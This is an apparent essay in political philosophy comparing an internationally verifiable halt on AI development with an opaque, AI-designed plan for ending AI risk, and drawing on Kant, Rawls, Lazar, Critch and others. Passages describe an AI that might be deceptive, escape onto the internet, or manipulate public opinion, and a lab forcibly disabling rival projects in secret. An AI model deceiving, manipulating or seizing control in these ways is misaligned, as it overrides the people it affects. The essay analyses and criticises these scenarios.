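# Legitimacy as a reason to prefer publicly understandable plans for ending AI risk

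## What plans to end AI risk propose, and what makes a plan legitimate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of mental work people do, and a superintelligence would do that work far better than any person. Some researchers think that a badly built superintelligence would kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humanity. The staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, are among the most pessimistic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty describes catastrophe as the most likely result of building a superintelligence with present methods.

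People worried about AI risk have proposed various ways to end it. Some proposals are political, and an ordinary newspaper reader could explain them. Others rely on AI to do what people cannot, and AI might produce the strongest of these plans in a form that no human understands. Humanity could then have to choose between a plan it can follow and one that is more likely to work. Power over people normally needs their consent in some form, and it is hard to see how anyone can consent to a plan they cannot understand. Is that a good enough reason to choose the weaker plan when failure may mean extinction?

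### Why one safe project may not be enough

One obvious plan for ending AI risk is for careful people to build AGI first. Even if their AGI is "aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, that does not make other laboratories' systems safe. Better algorithms and chips also keep lowering the cost of building a dangerous system, so more groups become able to build one, and a single careless group could cause a disaster.

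Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argued in a 2022 essay that if a friendly AI system does something mild and useful, such as improving public debate, Facebook's AI laboratory is still free to destroy the world six months later. If someone stops Facebook, he argued, some eager open-source group will do it a year later. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

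Here, the acute risk period means the time during which some group could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more broadly, as any time at which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, which includes the risk of nuclear war. A plan could end the period in the narrower sense by removing people's ability to build such an AI or by reliably preventing them from doing so. In practice, nearly all plans take the second approach, because nobody expects people to forget how to build AI.

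MIRI (2017) explained why the period of AI risk has to end before anything else can go well. Humanity does not yet know what a good long-run future looks like, and people who try to settle that question under time pressure will probably settle it badly. They need a stable period in which to think, which they cannot have while a catastrophe might happen in any given year. MIRI then reasoned backwards to the most likely way to end the danger, in which a well-run project builds an AGI with only the abilities it needs to develop some technology that ends it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later clarified, in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, that this was a guess at how the world might escape the danger, and that MIRI did not itself intend to build an AGI. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that an international agreement to halt AI progress had been one of its main objectives since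 2023, partly because policymakers had begun to take the risk seriously.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

A pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train large AI systems. This would stop the danger at least until someone rebuilt the factories. Yudkowsky chose the example to be frank about how frightening any such act would be. Some people in AI safety circles believe that a team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down every other AGI project, a view Critch described and criticized in an earlier post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022).

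A pivotal process reaches the same result as a pivotal act, but through many actions by many institutions. Critch's example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each supplied a part, with some designing the devices and others installing them on their own territory, it would be a pivotal process, which Critch considers safer and more feasible. The process also gives more parties the chance to refuse, which has some value, but governments and companies are not the public, and the whole process could happen without anyone asking the public.

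Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who runs the pulse emitters, how they monitor every computer in the world, and what they do to countries that will not submit. Yudkowsky also observed that things sound less alarming while they stay vague. Critch's post left out those details on purpose because it was about how an outcome comes about. But the objection matters for anyone who wants plans that people understand, because people can repeat a slogan without understanding the plan behind it. An understandable plan is one whose aims, methods, limits and main risks an attentive member of the public can follow, and the immune system as Critch sketched it does not meet that standard.

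### Who understands the plan, and who can check it

The other extreme is an opaque plan, whose workings and full consequences no human can follow even when its text is published. Many plans fall between these extremes because a few experts understand them but the public does not.

MIRI's 2017 scenario falls in that middle. MIRI says the developers of the decisive system would need to know what problem each part was working on and why the parts together were safe, and would have to state and check every assumption behind that explanation. The project would also need strong security and "research closure", which means keeping its results private. The secrecy has a sensible motive, since open publication might give the method to somebody careless. But it would let insiders examine the whole project in detail while everyone outside knew almost nothing about it.

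A plan can be closed to the public because its reasoning is too intricate for lay people, and often for experts too, or because somebody is withholding it. The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls the first complexity opacity and the second proprietary opacity. They feel much the same to the people affected, but they need very different remedies. A government can order a company to publish its files, but that won't make a thousand-dimensional calculation intuitive.

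Whether a plan can be verified and whether people can consent to it are separate questions. Verifying a plan means establishing that it will do what the planner claims, whether the planner is a person, an institution or an AI system. A few competent and honest checkers can do this on everyone's behalf, but their approval is not consent, which has to come from the people affected. People can also consent to a plan they cannot verify themselves. For example, every voter can understand a ban on very large AI training runs, but no voter can personally confirm that there are no secret data centres.

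A computer can check a formal proof that no person has read, so some verification is possible without human understanding. But the check covers only the theorem as written, and people must still judge whether the theorem captures what they care about. Understanding an AI system is also different from understanding the plans it produces, just as an engineer may know exactly how a chess program works without knowing why it made a particular move. MIRI's condition applied to the AI system, not to the technology the system went on to design.

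### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over people, as distinct from the ability to do so. Whoever carries out a plan to end AI risk exercises enormous power, by forbidding things, seizing things or changing the world everyone lives in. Good intentions do not settle whether they have the right to do this.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that power over them is rightly exercised. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in this sense, and Abiri does so explicitly, following the political theorist David Beetham.

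An invented case shows the gap between the two. A party steals an election, hides the fraud so well that nobody ever finds out, and then governs rather well. People are content, and perceived legitimacy is high. But the party broke the law to get in, and it has no right to office because the voters chose someone else. Legality doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. South Africa's apartheid laws were valid statutes, but most of the population could not vote for the parliament that passed them.

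Abiri's real-world example is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, a clear gain by the usual measures of media, but the public kept asking why a few firms should set the rules. The firms responded by writing quasi-legal codes and offering appeals, and Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned opinions. In Abiri's judgement, this improved how the firms ruled but left unanswered the question of why they should rule at all. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full crisis of legitimacy. That seems right as a prediction about what people would believe, and the social media case is good evidence that performance alone does not win acceptance. But it doesn't show whether the public was right to withhold acceptance, since what people think of a power can differ from what they ought to think.

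The distinction matters especially when an AI makes the plan. An AI able to design an intervention that no human can follow could probably also design a publicity campaign that makes people welcome it. The campaign would give the intervention perceived legitimacy, but most people will feel that it still lacks something, namely legitimacy in the first sense.

The usual candidates for what makes a plan legitimate are consent, authorisation and accountability. Consent is a person's free agreement to something that others would otherwise have no right to do to them, though people dispute how much the person must know for the agreement to count. Authorisation is permission to act on someone's behalf, given by those entitled to give it, as when a client lets a lawyer settle a case. Accountability means that those who hold power must answer for its use to people who can correct or remove them. It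 is hard to secure for a plan that can only happen once, because there may be nothing left to correct afterwards.

### A halt that voters can follow

One of the two plans considered here is an international halt to dangerous AI development, in the version that MIRI's Technical Governance Team first published in November 2025. Its aim is simply to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Because software is hard to police, the plan would police the chips, which come from very few firms. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

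States would move every cluster larger than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, into monitored facilities. Limits on training would depend on the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Size of run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² operations | Developers report the run, and inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²³ operations | No post-training (further training of an existing model) |
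| Above 10²⁴ operations | No training at all |

For comparison, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The United States and China would govern the treaty by consensus, and other countries would join later. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could use targeted cyber or military force against a site where someone was developing superintelligence.

An attentive voter can follow all this, including the unpleasant part at the end. Few could explain why the line is at 10²⁴ rather than slightly higher, but its purpose is clear. Voters would not see everything, though, because the treaty's technical body, which could test new models, would keep the details secret by default. States could revisit the terms at a review conference every three years or leave on twelve months' notice, so the halt would hold off the danger only as long as they kept to it.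 MIRI presents the halt as a way to gain time for research into safe designs.

The proposal's weak point is adoption. In its conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that it would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. They add that the political will does not yet exist, and that progress in AI methods could weaken the agreement, because a cap on computation constrains developers less as they learn to do more with less. Events since have mostly supported their assessment. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), even as lawmakers and the heads of some of the largest technology firms were asking for a slowdown.

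By November the tone had softened slightly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence", in which the two countries would share testing methods and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. MIRI's sketch of a path to the treaty puts such channels near the start and negotiated limits on training much later. MIRI answers the charge of unrealism by arguing that political will is often absent until a crisis or a surge of public feeling produces it.

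### An intervention that nobody can follow

The other plan is a thought experiment. People ask a very capable AI system for the surest way to end the acute risk period, and it returns a design that lists software to release, devices to build and the order in which to do it all. Anyone may read the design, but even the best engineers cannot work out why the steps would lead to safety or what else they would cause. The system forecasts that the design is much more likely to succeed than the halt. That forecast is at least plausible, because whoever has the design could carry it out without any agreement between Washington and Beijing.

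Yudkowsky has argued that humans could not check any plan strong enough to end AI risk, and the passage that Critch reproduces describes falling back on "some cognitive system that can do things you could not figure out". The claim that such a plan is "likelier to work" still calls for caution, because nobody can test that estimate by examining the design. People can only test the machine's record on other questions and decide how far to trust it on this one.

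### Four positions

Those who agree on everything so far can still disagree about which plan to choose. Four positions cover most of the ground.

- Nobody can consent to what they cannot understand, so a planner who imposes an opaque plan wrongs the people it affects, however well things turn out.
- An understandable plan is also the better bet, because large plans depend on cooperation and correction, and people are poor at both when they cannot follow what is going on.
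- Keeping people alive comes before the other things that make power rightful, so when catastrophe is close enough a planner may act first and seek consent later.
- People can authorise a plan without understanding it, much as patients do with surgeons, provided that they freely choose whom to trust and can hold that party to account.

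## The argument that people cannot consent to what they do not understand

Most people would forgive a good deal in whoever saved their lives. Anyone who thinks that an opaque plan wrongs the people it saves therefore owes them an argument, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever carries out a plan to end the acute risk period governs the people it affects.
2. Nobody has a right to govern people who have not authorised it, however wise or kind the governor.
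3. People can authorise power only if they are able to tell whether its holder is using it rightfully.
4. Nobody can tell this about an opaque plan.
5. Saving humanity does not excuse governing people without the right to do so.

It follows that nobody should carry out an opaque plan, even one that would work. The last premise is the most doubtful, and some philosophers who defend the others do not accept it.

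### Kant and Rawls on publicity

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the idea in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it would defeat itself once made public. Suppose a small state separates two parts of a large one, and the large state plans to annex it to connect them. If the large state announced this plan, small states would unite against it and rival powers would want the small state for themselves. The plan works only in secret, which Kant took as a sign that it is unjust.

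Kant's test seems to fit pivotal acts well. A company that meant to disable every rival's chips could hardly announce its plan, since its rivals would protect their data centres and its own government would probably raid it. Kant also asked whether weaker states may attack a neighbour simply because it has grown strong enough to oppress them. He answered no, because a state that declared such a policy would invite the neighbour to strike first. An international halt does better on the test because it has to be public, as countries will hold back only if they know that others are doing the same. Kant added that policies which need publicity to succeed are in keeping with justice. However, the draft treaty allows force as a last resort, which is uncomfortably close to the preventive attack that Kant ruled out.

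Kant's publicity test does little to rule out a plan the public cannot understand, because a planner could publish the whole design and the principle behind it, which might be to do whatever the best available system recommends to prevent extinction. If the planner were strong enough, publishing these would not stop the plan. Kant conceded that those with decidedly superior power have no need to hide their plans, so passing the test does not prove a policy just.

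The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes other difficulties with the publicity test. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, yet the raid is not unjust. The raid passes if one tests a vaguer principle, that police may sometimes raid criminals unannounced, but then almost any policy passes if its author words it vaguely enough. The philosopher David Luban suggested that public resistance counts against a policy only when people have morally good grounds for resisting. That is sensible, but then those grounds, rather than publicity, determine whether the policy is just.

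*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy to superintelligence. In Rost's summary, political power is legitimate only when its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. They must also be able to justify it by "public reason", meaning reasons that they can reasonably expect every citizen to accept. Rost infers that a superintelligence whose reasoning citizens cannot follow undermines the public part of public reason.

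How far this counts against an opaque plan depends on who adopts it. Rawls's principle covers the essentials of a constitution, not every measure a government takes under it, so a parliament may properly vote for a flood barrier whose engineering few members understand. Anyone can also follow the reasoning that the system has a good record and predicts the plan will work. But a design able to stop everyone on earth from building a dangerous AI probably changes who holds power, which is a constitutional matter, and nobody can say in advance whether it would leave the constitution intact. Rawls also framed the principle for the citizens of one state, whereas the world has no constitution and the plan would bind people in other countries who had no vote.

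Rawls also wanted the rules of a just society to be clear enough that people could follow them and see others following them. G. A. Cohen objected that people in wartime Britain rightly felt bound to do their bit, although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a possible reply, that unclear demands are tolerable when the burden on people is small compared with what everyone gains, and less tolerable as the burden grows. Averting extinction is about as large a gain as there could be. But applying this reply requires some idea of the burden, and nobody knows what burden an opaque plan would impose.

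### Lazar's argument from power to explanation

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes the most detailed case in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He had welfare algorithms and social media feeds in mind, but most of the steps in his argument also apply to plans for ending AI risk.

Lazar starts with power, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. Even when used for good ends, power exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, sets some people above others, and takes decisions about shared life away from the community. So the holder must have a good purpose, use power in the right way, and have the right to use it. Using it in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, means using no more power than the purpose requires, following public rules that apply to everyone, and giving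 people the means to challenge decisions and replace those who make them. The right to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

Under Lazar's publicity requirement, a reasonably competent citizen, not just an expert, must also be able to tell that all this is so. The main argument for the requirement compares authorisation with consent, and it is doubtful whether consent is effective when people do not know what they are agreeing to. People also need to know what they have authorised in order to withdraw their authorisation.

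In one of Lazar's examples, a town has a computer pick 100 litter constables at random. The computer notifies only the people it picks and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter but cannot prove they are a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give the constables authority.

Citizens cannot judge whether power is legitimate unless those who hold it can explain their decisions. The powerful therefore owe explanations, chiefly to the political community as a whole, because that community authorises their power.

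Whether carrying out a plan counts as governing depends on what the plan does. For Lazar, to govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. A design that prevented anyone from ever training a dangerous model would surely count, because it would enforce a norm on the whole world. Offering everyone better computer security would not, because people could decline it. With an opaque plan, nobody knows which of these they are getting, and that seems a good reason to hold it to the stricter standard for governing.

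Lazar's claim about understanding is weaker than the one in the numbered argument, though. Lazar calls uninformed consent "dubiously" effective, not void, and treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree. Lazar also considers someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well, and judges this person less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Humanity would be in much the same position if it carried out a plan it did not understand and survived. It would have lost some self-determination, which is a real loss but does not amount to a prohibition on such plans.

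### Which explanations people need

Lazar argues that citizens need to understand only enough to know whether power over them is legitimate. This does not require explaining what goes on inside a model, and going through its trillion parameters would not help. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Anyone can understand that without knowing how the software worked.

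Lazar does require a set of more ordinary explanations, and the halt and the opaque plan differ sharply in how many of these they could supply.

| What people must be able to find out | The halt | The opaque plan |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | Published limits on chips and training runs | The steps, but not what they would end up forbidding |
| What evidence the decision rests on | Arguments about AI risk that experts dispute in public | The system's forecast and its past record |
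| Whether like cases get like treatment | Mostly, since the limits are the same everywhere | Unknown |
| Whether slightly different evidence would have changed the decision | People can argue it through | Only by asking this system or another one |
| Which people made the decision, and who authorised them | Governments, by treaty | Whoever launches it, and the record could be complete |
| Which value judgements went into it | Governments would have to defend them | Buried in the design |

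The opaque plan could have an impeccable paper trail and still do badly, because the gaps in its explanation concern what the plan does to people, not how the AI that wrote it works. The MIRI treaty would be just as easy to explain if an inscrutable system had drafted it word for word. So Lazar's concession about technical explanations does not excuse opaque plans.

Substitutes for explanation do not help much either. Abiri suggests that an institution that cannot explain each decision can publish stable principles about what its system will and will not do, and give people a way to have decisions reviewed. A planner could promise that the plan will not disable hospitals, but nobody could check the design against that promise, and a plan carried out only once leaves little to review.

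Publishing a plan is not the same as getting permission to carry it out. Abiri (2026) makes this point in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* about the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Publishing it made it transparent, but Anthropic still decided what went into it. Likewise, a company could publish a perfectly clear plan for ending AI risk and carry it out without the public ever having authorised it.

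A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would rather have a drug that works better than one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that trials can measure what the drug does, and that patients in a decent health system have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. But nobody can run a trial of a plan that happens once, and people can't take for granted that the AI is trustworthy and shares their interests, since that is what they would most like to know.

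Lazar also allows secrecy where openness would defeat the purpose. For example, an army can explain its AI-assisted decisions to elected representatives in private. This exception would cover a secret plan that the representatives could understand, but not an opaque one, which they would understand no better than anyone else.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Even if the system has found the best way to save humanity, and everyone knows that its forecast is right, this does not give it the right to carry out the plan. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know exactly what you should eat, but this gives the dietician no right to padlock your fridge. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that an AI able to predict every effect of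 its actions would still face constraints of legitimacy, because people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures.

Estlund's point is sound, but it concerns who decides, and it applies whether or not anyone understands the plan. It would count equally against a group of experts who imposed the halt by force. It also does not rule out an elected government taking a machine's advice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a reason to worry about that too. Authorisation is supposed to be conditional, but hardly anyone would feel qualified to resist a judgement they believed to be superintelligent, and if the government always took the advice, the system would in effect be making the decisions.

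*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contains a counter-argument. If people were certain about what they ought to do, all things considered, that certainty alone would justify coercion, and democratic approval is needed to justify it only because they are uncertain. Hardly anyone doubts that humanity should avoid extinction. But any plan also settles who bears the burdens and what sort of world follows, and people are far from certain about those questions. An opaque plan settles them without anyone knowing how.

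The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom supports a separate objection. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost argues that by this standard even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Whoever controlled the machinery of an opaque plan might well be able to interfere with people arbitrarily. If the machinery ran by itself, nobody could rule out a back door.

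The halt also fits Pettit's standard poorly, since two powers would run it and members could use force in a country that never joined. A small country might fairly call that domination, although it could see what power the others held and complain about it.

Lazar declines to use Pettit's ideal, partly because nobody could remove the possibility of domination, and instead measures freedom by the risk of wrongful interference. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a worse master than whoever ran either plan, so by Lazar's measure a plan that made such a superintelligence less likely would, in that respect, make people freer.

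### The defence of secret morality

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, have a principled reason to resist the demand for publicity. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He compared lying with celibacy, since either would be disastrous if everyone took it up. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, because most people will still want to marry. But if society announced that people may lie when they like, the feeling against lying would weaken. So utilitarians may do well to tell the occasional useful lie and keep the rule that allows it secret. Sidgwick added that they should also keep secret their view that such rules may be hidden.

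A planner could reason in the same way. Suppose a laboratory judges, correctly, that in its exceptional position it should disable every other AI project without asking. If it defended this in public, a dozen less careful laboratories would decide they were exceptional too. So it acts in secret and publicly condemns such acts.

Bernard Williams called this kind of view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because an enlightened few rule by a theory that they consider their subjects unfit to hold. Luban calls the view "conspiratorial utilitarianism" when the few also hide the fact that they are hiding something. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 paper, *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They accepted that the doctrine conflicts with Kant's and Rawls's view that moral principles must be fit for publication. But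 they argued that if consequences make actions right, and publicity has consequences, then secrecy will sometimes make the difference between a right act and a wrong one. They thought this could also explain why people disapprove of some acts that consequentialism requires.

The reasoning is hard to fault given that starting point, but it is much less help to a real planner. The planner would have to know that its own case was the exception, when every laboratory in the example would think the same of itself. Secrecy would also keep out the people most likely to point out a mistake. The reasoning also fits opaque plans badly, because Sidgwick's enlightened few understood the doctrine they hid from everyone else, whereas no person understands an opaque plan, though the machine may.

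*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (September 2026), claimed that a large share of AI developers are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, that the wider public does not share their outlook, and that these developers might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. The piece is polemical, and utilitarian views do not make anyone a conspirator. But if it is even half right about those views, the people best placed to carry out a secret plan are also unusually likely to find Sidgwick persuasive.

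### Lazar's exception for extremely valuable goals

Lazar's conclusion contains an exception. Power without legitimacy and authority is impermissible "unless necessary to achieve some extremely valuable goal". If preventing human extinction is not such a goal, nothing is. So one of the most careful defenders of publicity does not hold that carrying out an opaque plan is always wrong. (Lazar lets an important enough end outweigh legitimacy, whereas the political theorist Ross Mittiga counts safety as part of legitimacy itself.)

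This abandons the absolute prohibition in the case where it would matter most. But Lazar allows the exception only when nobody could achieve a comparably valuable end by less objectionable means. If a halt would probably succeed, an opaque plan is not necessary, even if it is slightly more likely to work. If a halt is hopeless, the condition does not rule out an opaque plan. Between those cases, a lot depends on the word "comparably", and Lazar does not say how large a difference in the chance of survival would stop two plans from being comparable. Most people would probably call a 60% chance comparable with a 55% chance, but few would say the same of 90% and 10%.

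Somebody also has to judge that the plan is necessary, and planners tend to be too generous when assessing their own plans. If the public makes the judgement, it in effect authorises the plan, and the planner no longer needs the exception. If the planner judges alone, people cannot tell whether the exception applies, and the publicity requirement was meant to let them tell whether power over them is rightful.

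Lazar also holds that the objections to unauthorised power leave a "moral residue" even when overriding them is justified. Since legitimacy comes in degrees, a planner in an emergency should presumably still provide as much of it as time allows. The planner could at least name who made the decision, publish their reasons, and give up control of the machinery afterwards.

### The risk that nobody agreed to

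The mathematician Olle Häggström gives reasons to doubt that doing nothing is the innocent choice, as the argument has so far assumed. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge with a family in the back, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the family. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was deciding whether to release GPT-5, he had asked very few of the other eight billion people, perhaps none, for permission to risk their lives.

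Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from GPT-5, and it may have been tiny. Häggström objects to the practice of building ever more capable systems without asking people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

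The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for this sort of gamble. Before the test, three Manhattan Project physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but considered further work highly desirable, and the project went ahead.

The symmetry objection is that if an opaque plan wrongs people because they never agreed to it, then AI developers are already wronging them in the same way, and refusing every plan that lacks consent leaves that wrong in place. If people die in a catastrophe that nobody asked them about, they gain nothing from their would-be rescuers having respected their right to be asked.

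The complaint that AI developers act without people's consent has become fairly common. Rost reports that prominent researchers consider developing superintelligence without humanity-wide consent an impermissible imposition. Aguirre (2023) argues that humanity must decide how far to go, and should close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a Truthdig opinion piece, accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent.

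The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Rost counts over 133,000 signatories. Scher and colleagues quote the phrase about buy-in when arguing for their treaty. Buy-in is weaker than consent, since it could mean only that most people like the idea.

Getting full consent from everyone is not feasible. Häggström explains that informed consent in medicine includes the right to refuse, and that no large project could go ahead if every person could veto it. Häggström instead asks for democratic consent from the population as a whole, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it, and observes that nothing like this exists today.

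The same relaxed standard should apply to plans to end the risk. A halt would also hurt people who never agreed to it, such as patients who might have been cured sooner without it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

The symmetry is not perfect, however. A passenger who stops the taxi driver from jumping the bridge does not need the driver's permission, and hardly needs the other passengers'. A halt is mostly like that, because it stops some people from endangering the rest, and everyone can see its drawbacks. An opaque plan is more like taking the wheel and turning down an unlit road because a machine recommends it. The passengers escape one risk they never accepted but face another that only the machine has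 estimated. If the machine is right, they are better off, and that may justify the turn. They can still object that nobody asked them, especially if there was time to ask.

It also matters who proposes the plan. Lazar holds that consent counts only when people have a reasonable alternative to consenting. Taken strictly, that would invalidate a dying patient's consent to a dangerous operation. Most people think such consent is valid, perhaps because the surgeon did not cause the illness. A company that had helped create the danger, and then offered a plan the public could not understand as the only way to end it, would be in a much worse position than the surgeon, because it had helped remove the alternatives. Consent to its plan would be suspect even if a majority voted for it. The same vote would carry more weight if the proposal came from a government that had tried to stop the AI race.

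## The argument that plans people understand work better

The argument from consent would apply even if an opaque plan worked perfectly. Another argument, which doesn't depend on rights, is that legitimacy is useful in practice. Ending the acute risk period requires many people to cooperate, or at least to stay out of the way, and they tend to do neither when someone is about to change their world by means they don't understand. An opaque plan that looks stronger may therefore be less likely to succeed than one people understand.

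This argument depends on perceived legitimacy. People would resist a planner they all believed had no right to act, even if they were wrong, and would not resist a usurper they all trusted. The argument therefore gives planners a reason to seek trust, but a reason to deserve it only to the extent that people can find out whether they do.

### The costs of merely intending a pivotal act

Andrew Critch made the best-known version of the case in two 2022 posts. The earlier one is mostly about what happens before anyone acts. Critch asks readers to imagine an institution that plans to use a safe AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. The force need not be violent. The institution might hack its competitors and wipe their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware without hurting anyone, generate media campaigns until the law closed its competitors down, or show what it could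 do and threaten them.

Critch expects the trouble to start with hiring, because the institution needs staff who will accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people will find it hard to work in good faith with outsiders, and other organisations will keep their distance. Within the team, a sense of "us against the world" is hard to keep up as the team grows and people leave for other employers. A recruit who voices an ordinary doubt starts to look like someone who might betray the plan, so colleagues stop trusting each other. If the team does get hold of a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may do something rash that makes a catastrophe more likely.

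Critch is just as worried about the effect on competitors. If one laboratory plans to disable the rest, AI development becomes a winner-take-all contest, and the prize includes the chance to impose the winner's own theory of safety. That gives the others a reason to hurry and take more risks. Their staff may also fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the laboratory's own chief executive has reason to worry. Developers willing to break the law for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and one of them could leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

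These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch offers no data for them. The Manhattan Project gives some support to both sides. Most of its more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were making, and it still produced a bomb in about three years. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with communist convictions, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, much like the leak in Critch's thumb drive example. The project also had the backing of an elected government in a declared war. A company planning to disable its competitors would have neither, so it would probably have more trouble keeping its employees loyal.

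The point about racing looks weaker now. AI companies have raced hard since 2022 for ordinary commercial reasons, and as far as outsiders know, none of them was planning to shut down the rest by force. Planning a pivotal act would probably intensify the race, but by less than it would have in a calmer industry. Some defenders of pivotal acts doubt that it would intensify the race at all, because if most serious developers agreed that someone had to end the danger, they might cooperate with each other and race only against the minority who wanted no limits.

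Other readers disliked the social pressure in Critch's advice. They argued that if people treat pivotal acts as something only villains discuss, those who believe in them will stop saying so, and public discussion of AI risk will become less honest. This is awkward for an argument that favours openness, but it is an objection to shunning the topic, not to Critch's account of the effects of intending a pivotal act.

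### Why it matters who acts

Critch has heard the case for pivotal acts from dozens of people and agrees with them that one safe project would not stop somebody else from building an unsafe AGI. But Critch rejects their conclusion that the first group to succeed should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware. They ask what will happen if "the group allows" other projects to continue, while Critch would say "the world allows". Critch's reply depends on this difference. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling abilities first. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so no group has to stop the other projects alone, by force, at the last minute.

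Critch does want humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or a reckless country was building one, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them. Apart from the racing and the fear, Critch argues that having an AGI carry out, or even prescribe, an invasive intervention on the world is dangerous because the AGI might be deceptive in ways that nobody understands.

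That reason applies directly to an opaque plan, whoever adopts it. Critch's other reasons are about force and who uses it. Anyone can understand a plan to burn all the GPUs, and a laboratory that intended to do it would cause every harm on Critch's list. An opaque plan that the United Nations had commissioned and debated in public would cause fewer of them. So Critch's argument supports plans that many parties carry out, which are not quite the same as plans that many people understand. The two usually go together, since a government will rarely agree to take part without knowing what it would have to do.

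One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter explained that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world in which most institutions do not care about extinction from AI. Telling them that this is the UN's job does not help if they have no way of convincing the UN. On this view, they are more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, but they are not committing a fallacy. The commenter thought this was the main source of disagreement, and that seems right. Since then, the persuasion has worked on some American lawmakers and technology executives but not on President Trump, whose agreement matters more for a halt.

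### The objection that the immune system is only vague

Critch's example of a pivotal process is an "AI immune system" that many states and companies would build together. Critch thinks this would be safer than a pivotal act because it can happen gradually, without changing the whole world at once. Critch also thinks it is more feasible, since nobody would alarm others by trying to transform the world alone, and no lab would have to recruit people who think like villains. Critch does not predict that humanity will manage it, and concedes that coordinating so many parties is burdensome.

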